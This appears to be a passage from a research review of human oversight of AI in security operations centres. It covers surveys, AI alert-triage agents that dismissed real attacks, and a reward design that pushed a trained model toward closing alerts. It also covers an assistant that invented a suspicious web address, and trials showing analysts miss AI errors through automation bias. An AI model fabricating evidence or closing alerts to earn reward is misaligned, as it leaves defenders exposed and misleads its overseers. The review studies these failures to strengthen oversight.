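Companies that have had problems with AI do not necessarily want more review. In Zapier's survey, 38% of executives said their company had suffered negative consequences after using AI without human review. Among executives whose organizations had had AI-related problems, 49% said their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of the others. Similarly, in VentureBeat's July survey, organizations that had relied on a misleading test were the most likely to remove people from the process.

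Gillespie suggests that hurried reviewers may be approving work they have no time to check, or that companies with more oversight may notice more errors. Alternatively, the companies automating fastest may have both the most failures and the least patience with approvals. Gillespie also claims that companies approving every feasible action get no better output than those that review only high-stakes work. Zapier's published results include no comparison of output quality, so they cannot support that claim.

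### Building, narrowing or dropping manual review

Narrowing fits the surveys best of the three descriptions, but only as a description of current practice. Many companies let AI do routine work alone and choose what to review based on legal risk, cost or reversibility. None of these surveys followed the same companies over time, so they do not show that the reviewed share of decisions has fallen. Companies were already making a similar distinction in July 2025, when 43% of 603 leaders surveyed by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services trusted AI agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, as reported by Fortune (2025).

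There is also some evidence that companies are building human review. ISACA's full poll results (2026) show that the share with a formal AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year. When VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most, the most common answer was human review, although its lead over monitoring tools was too small to be meaningful. However, only 21% of the 3,235 business and IT leaders Deloitte surveyed said they had mature governance for AI agents, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. Deloitte's definition of such governance includes clear rules on which decisions need human approval.

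A company can review more AI decisions than before but a smaller share of the total. If its staff review 1,000 of 2,000 AI decisions one year and 1,500 of 10,000 the next, the number reviewed rises by 50%, but the share falls from 50% to 15%.

The evidence that companies are dropping manual review altogether is much weaker. Only 15% of Zapier's respondents said their company's AI tasks run without human approval, though the bypassed policies suggest that review is also skipped in places where a company officially requires it.

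The newest EY survey raises doubts about how firmly companies reserve important decisions for people. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said their organizations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery controls across most or all of their agents. Even if all of that 6% were among the 41%, the other 35% would be letting agents handle material decisions without controls that broad.

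## Trials and deployments: whether reviewers catch AI errors

Reviewers catch some AI errors, but they are worst at catching those that hide an attack. In a randomized trial by Microsoft, analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that an AI agent had wrongly labeled harmless, while analysts who saw no AI verdict missed 17% of such emails. AI models that triage alerts without a reviewer have also dismissed many attacks, although careful design can sharply reduce the number.

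### AI triage without a reviewer

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested AI triage in a simulation based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulator produced about 415,000 log events a day for 200 people and their systems, and inserted 26 types of attack among harmless activity that resembled them. Language models received the resulting alerts, each with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close any alert they classified as benign with at least 70% confidence.

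The models removed about 90% of the false positives. They also missed 31% to 44% of the attacks they were given, closing every alert about the attack and leaving analysts nothing to find. Because one attack often sets off several alerts, a model can wrongly close a larger share of alerts than of attacks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 45% of the alerts that showed an attack.

A safer version limited in advance which alerts the model could close. Rare, severe signals and high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only with at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and erased none of them, while false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it erased four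 attacks. The limit worked mainly by keeping the model from deciding most of the detected attacks. It had no effect on the 82 attacks that never produced alerts.

Canale also trained a small model for triage. It gave every answer a confidence score of 90%, so the threshold never stopped it from closing anything.

The training shows how a designer can unintentionally build in a preference for closing alerts. The model earned 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 point for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false positive. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it to review earns 0.5p. Closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that followed this incentive exactly would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. After six training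 runs, the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about attack types it had not seen before, up from 36%. Canale considers the incentive a plausible cause but could not test it directly.

Canale then compared automatic containment with a person checking every alert in a simulated security operations center. Automation contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, and about 2 of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity. With a person checking every alert, the center contained 32 attacks, but the median time rose to 28.7 minutes and the number of reviews rose from 6 a day to 76. These results give some support to each side of the argument about speed, but Canale modeled the reviewers' queue and did not test real analysts.

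### Why agents dismissed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues studied how AI agents end up closing alerts about real attacks. They gave five common agent designs the same 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of them from an attack. Every design used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and could search the surrounding logs. The simplest design, which made up to three searches and answered in one pass, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four used more computation but missed more, up to 70.2%.

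The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, though it may only have meant that the agent had searched for the wrong thing. One design, which chose each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without finding any records, and 211 of these (18%) concerned attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of all alerts, so finding no records was almost worthless as evidence that an alert was harmless.

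Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In most of the first design's reversals, the agent found no new records and only reinterpreted the old ones. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though closing an alert may end the investigation permanently.

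Tsegai and colleagues built a system called AIDA to address these problems. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA treats an empty search as inconclusive. It closes an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or the search was sufficiently complete.

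AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, but nearly all the alerts it sent were real attacks. It cost about 11 cents an alert, compared with less than 2 cents for the simplest design.

The reduction in missed attacks probably came from the way AIDA's first agent gathered evidence, rather than from the debate between agents. In a test on 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system. The second and third agents reduced false alarms. In the main test, the third agent overturned 31 of the first agent's verdicts, each of which would have escalated a harmless alert.

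These results come from a narrow set of attacks. All but five of the attack alerts concerned two kinds of web scanning, and AIDA missed four of those five, but it caught 95% of attack alerts in a second scenario with more varied attacks. AIDA's F1 score on the 300 alerts ranged from 0.10 to 0.95 depending on which of five open-weight models it used. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet studied how analysts use AIDA's findings.

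### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, tested security analysts with and without help from a Microsoft AI agent. Each of 167 outside analysts classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations and were told how accurate it was. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know that AI was involved. Analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate.

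The agent had made no errors on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue to measure directly whether reviewers caught them. One was a malicious email labeled harmless and the other was a harmless email labeled malicious, each with a plausible explanation for the false verdict.

In the best-known result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no errors and that, as in the actual product, nobody reviews the emails it labels harmless. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain. If the agent's precision and recall are both 80% and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the figure is 3.1 times.

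Accuracy also depends on how good the agent is. The two right-hand columns again assume that nobody reviews the emails the agent calls harmless.

| Measure | Analysts without AI | With an agent that makes no errors | With an agent at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Bono reports that F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93, a 77% improvement. Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. With the less accurate agent, recall was lower than without AI, although the difference could be due to chance.

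The analysts' responses to each kind of verdict show where review failed.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analyst also said malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | Analyst also said harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | Analyst also said malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | Analyst also said harmless | 46% | 17% |

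Analysts who saw a false verdict of "harmless" were 2.7 times as likely as the others to miss the attack (about 26 of 56, compared with 9 of 52). Each analyst had only one such email, so the counts are small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

Trusting the agent was still reasonable on average. Analysts who saw its verdicts correctly classified about 17 of the 20 emails it called harmless in each queue, compared with 13 for the control group. Those who saw the verdicts made fewer errors in total but mistook more malicious emails for harmless ones.

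Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent calls harmless, since they usually agree with it. The trial's figures suggest a larger benefit. If 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80, analysts confirm about 70 of those. If they also review the other 20 with the agent's verdict on the screen, they find about 11 more. If they review those 20 as well as the control group did, they find about 17 more. Whether the extra review is worth the time depends on how many harmless emails analysts must read to find these attacks.

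Bono also argues that analysts did not simply approve the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. The data support this, because the control group called the same harmless emails malicious almost as often. But this also means the analysts judged these emails poorly with or without AI, so removing automation bias would not have helped much.

The approval formula discussed with the ISC2 guidance assumed that a reviewer stops 80% of wrong actions, but Microsoft's analysts rejected only 46% of wrong malicious verdicts. At that rate, requiring approval before isolating the payment server in the earlier example would save $9,200 on average and cost $9,050, a net gain of $150. The analysts also rejected 12% of correct malicious verdicts. If letting an attack continue costs $200,000, those rejections would add an average of $21,600 to the cost of requiring approval, which would then lose money.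 Reviewers may judge servers better than emails, but a company would have to measure that.

### Gains in simulation and behavior in a live SOC

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared how 148 analysts investigated simulated incidents with and without an AI tool from Dropzone, which sponsored the study. Analysts with the tool were 22% to 29% more accurate and finished 45% to 61% faster. These are averages, and the study's summary does not cover how often analysts caught the tool's mistakes. A tool that is usually right can raise average accuracy even if analysts accept all its errors, as Microsoft's results for harmless verdicts illustrate.

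In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers handling real alerts. Two of the researchers spent 14 months working as analysts in a university's SOC and built an AI assistant for it. The assistant searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report with a verdict. It cannot close a ticket or change any system. Between April 29 and July 31, 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets.

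The analyst and the assistant reached the same verdict on 72 tickets, or 67%. On 29 others, only one of them was uncertain. In most of these cases, the assistant marked the ticket uncertain and the analyst closed it as benign. Many came from one detection rule about a tunneling service, which would look odd in many companies but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no tool that could provide that information.

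On the remaining seven tickets, the assistant labeled the ticket malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. Only one was a clear AI error. A computer had contacted a harmless address-lookup service, and the alert cited a known malware sample to explain why such contact can be suspicious. The assistant wrongly reported that this malware was on the computer. Banstola and colleagues consider the other six judgment calls. In four of them, traffic from a cloud provider's address with a clean reputation matched an attack signature, but the firewall had already blocked it. The assistant gave more weight to the signature, and the analyst to the block.

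The published counts also imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study cannot show whether every verdict was right or the analysts missed some errors, as Microsoft's analysts did. The seven disagreements show that analysts will overrule an AI that raises a false alarm, but not whether they will catch an attack it misses.

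Analysts checked some of the assistant's claims. In one report, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Such questions were fairly rare, since analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets. They also deleted the assistant's stated doubts from 26 reports before filing them. The deletions may have been justified, but anyone who reads only the final report will not learn that the AI was unsure.

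Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant's three most frequent users saved 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The estimate relies partly on the analysts' memory of how long tickets took before they used the assistant. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it, so they may have picked ones it handled well.

### Automation bias outside security

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by locking an innocent employee's account because the software recommends it. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes evidence of automation bias in aviation, medical diagnosis and writing with chatbots. It adds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task,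 the interface and how accountable people are.

One experiment suggests that reviewers catch fewer AI errors when correcting them takes a little extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to type the correct value. The second group rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through.

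The extra step did not make people less accurate overall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Accuracy was 68% with the step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. In security, though, a step that discourages people from challenging a benign verdict could do harm even if overall accuracy stays the same.

Participants were no more accurate when the best 10% could earn a bonus, and they did not catch more errors after seeing three wrong suggestions in a row at the start. People with a less favorable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. The type of error made a larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. A SOC analyst may similarly notice a wrong address in an AI's report but miss a flawed inference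 about what the activity means.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time.

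Those rates include rounds in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public 18%. The cadets knew more about AI and had received military training, which may explain the difference. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and they did not test the effect of training separately.

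Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% to 45% of rounds. This figure seems to overstate the problem. The analysis covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes many in which the participant already agreed with the AI. A participant who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice.

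Experts can also follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help after first making their own. They switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and replacing a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all the estimates. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. An analyst with two minutes to approve a lockout may face a similar risk.

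The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing automation bias used online workers with little stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did their usual kind of work, which is a good reason not to apply every laboratory result to a SOC. However, Microsoft's trial gave professional analysts a familiar task and paid them for accuracy, and it still found a large effect when the AI wrongly judged something harmless.

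### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green reviews 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and argues that people mostly lack the ability to do so as the policies assume. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 require oversight to be meaningful.

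Green argues that agencies adopt an algorithm because they expect it to judge better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Spotting mistakes can be harder than making the original decision. Green cites research in which people accepted bad advice and rejected good advice, and reports that London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Giving reviewers more authority does not help if they use it badly. Explanations may not help either, because they can increase trust in an algorithm even when it is wrong.

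Green also objects that, under these policies, a reviewer's presence can justify the use of a poor algorithm and shift the blame for its errors to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible, since they had chosen to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

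The newer results support only part of the first argument. Microsoft's analysts could tell correct AI verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, so their reviews did add information. They rejected 54% of wrong "harmless" verdicts but only 14% of correct ones, and they rejected wrong "malicious" verdicts nearly four times as often as correct ones.

Roughly five out of six of the analysts' objections to a verdict of harmless were nevertheless mistaken. Each queue contained 19 correct verdicts of harmless and one false one. On average, analysts rejected about 2.7 of the correct verdicts, and they rejected the false one about half the time. This fits Green's finding that people usually override algorithms wrongly, but the error rate was high largely because the agent was usually right. Overriding may still be worthwhile, because a mistaken rejection may take a few minutes to investigate, while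 a correct one may stop an intrusion.

Green's point about blame applies to the university SOC. Banstola and colleagues explain that the analyst who closes a ticket must take responsibility for the decision, even if the AI gave wrong information. If an analyst accepts a convincing but false report, the managers who chose the assistant and set the workload should share that responsibility. Otherwise the analyst alone would be blamed for a kind of error that professionals in Microsoft's trial missed nearly half the time.

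Green proposes that an agency first show evidence that its algorithm is suitable and that human oversight of it works, then obtain public approval. A private company has no equivalent of public approval, and many of its security decisions affect only machines. It can still require the evidence, which is especially important because reviewers' performance in the trials varied widely with the type of error.

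### What helps reviewers

A SOC can make it as easy for analysts to disagree with the AI as to agree with it. Some agencies that Green describes require staff to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval when they override an algorithm. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that such a rule will discourage some justified overrides. The audit trail still needs reasons, so a fairer rule would require a short reason for every decision, and at least as much evidence to close an alert as to escalate it.

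Reviewers also benefit from evidence they can check quickly. The university's analysts largely avoided the AI assistant until it began attaching screenshots from the services it had consulted. The model wrote the text of each report but could not produce the images, so a screenshot showed that a lookup had happened, though not that it was relevant. In the ticket with the misreported malware, the assistant had looked up a real malware sample, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but misleading.

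Training has a more limited effect. Green cites research showing that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. This is a problem for rules like the EU AI Act's, which ask companies to help reviewers stay aware of the bias. The cadets' results are more encouraging, but nobody has shown that training caused those results.

The AI could also give no answer when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, reports that this approach reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. In a SOC, an analyst might take the absence of a warning as a sign that an alert is harmless, so the screen would have to show clearly that the AI had not reached a verdict.

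A company can measure its reviewers the way Bono did, by planting errors. It could attach false "benign" verdicts to some alerts from simulated attacks and count how many the analysts catch. If they caught 54 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably lie between about 44% and 64%. Simulated attacks are safer for this than real ones because missing one does no harm.

The most direct remedy for automation bias is the one mentioned with the ISC2 guidance, having reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Green, who is skeptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which this improved people's decisions. It does not remove the bias, since the pathology experts and the cadets all judged first and some still switched to wrong answers. But if the SOC records the reviewer's first conclusion, it can send any disagreement with the AI to a second analyst instead of letting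 the first one defer to the AI unnoticed.

Hiding the AI's verdict until the analyst has decided takes extra time and produces more false alarms. Suppose an agent calls 1,000 emails harmless and is wrong about 50 of them, the error rate Bono gave the analysts. If reviewers see the verdicts and perform as they did in the trial, they find 27 of the 50 attacks and wrongly flag 133 harmless emails. If they judge without the verdicts, as the control group did, they find about 41 attacks and wrongly flag about 330 harmless emails, or about 14 more false alarms for each additional attack found. That may be too many for ordinary phishing reports, but hiding the verdict is probably worth the extra work for alerts about administrators' accounts and for the random sample of closed alerts that a SOC checks anyway.
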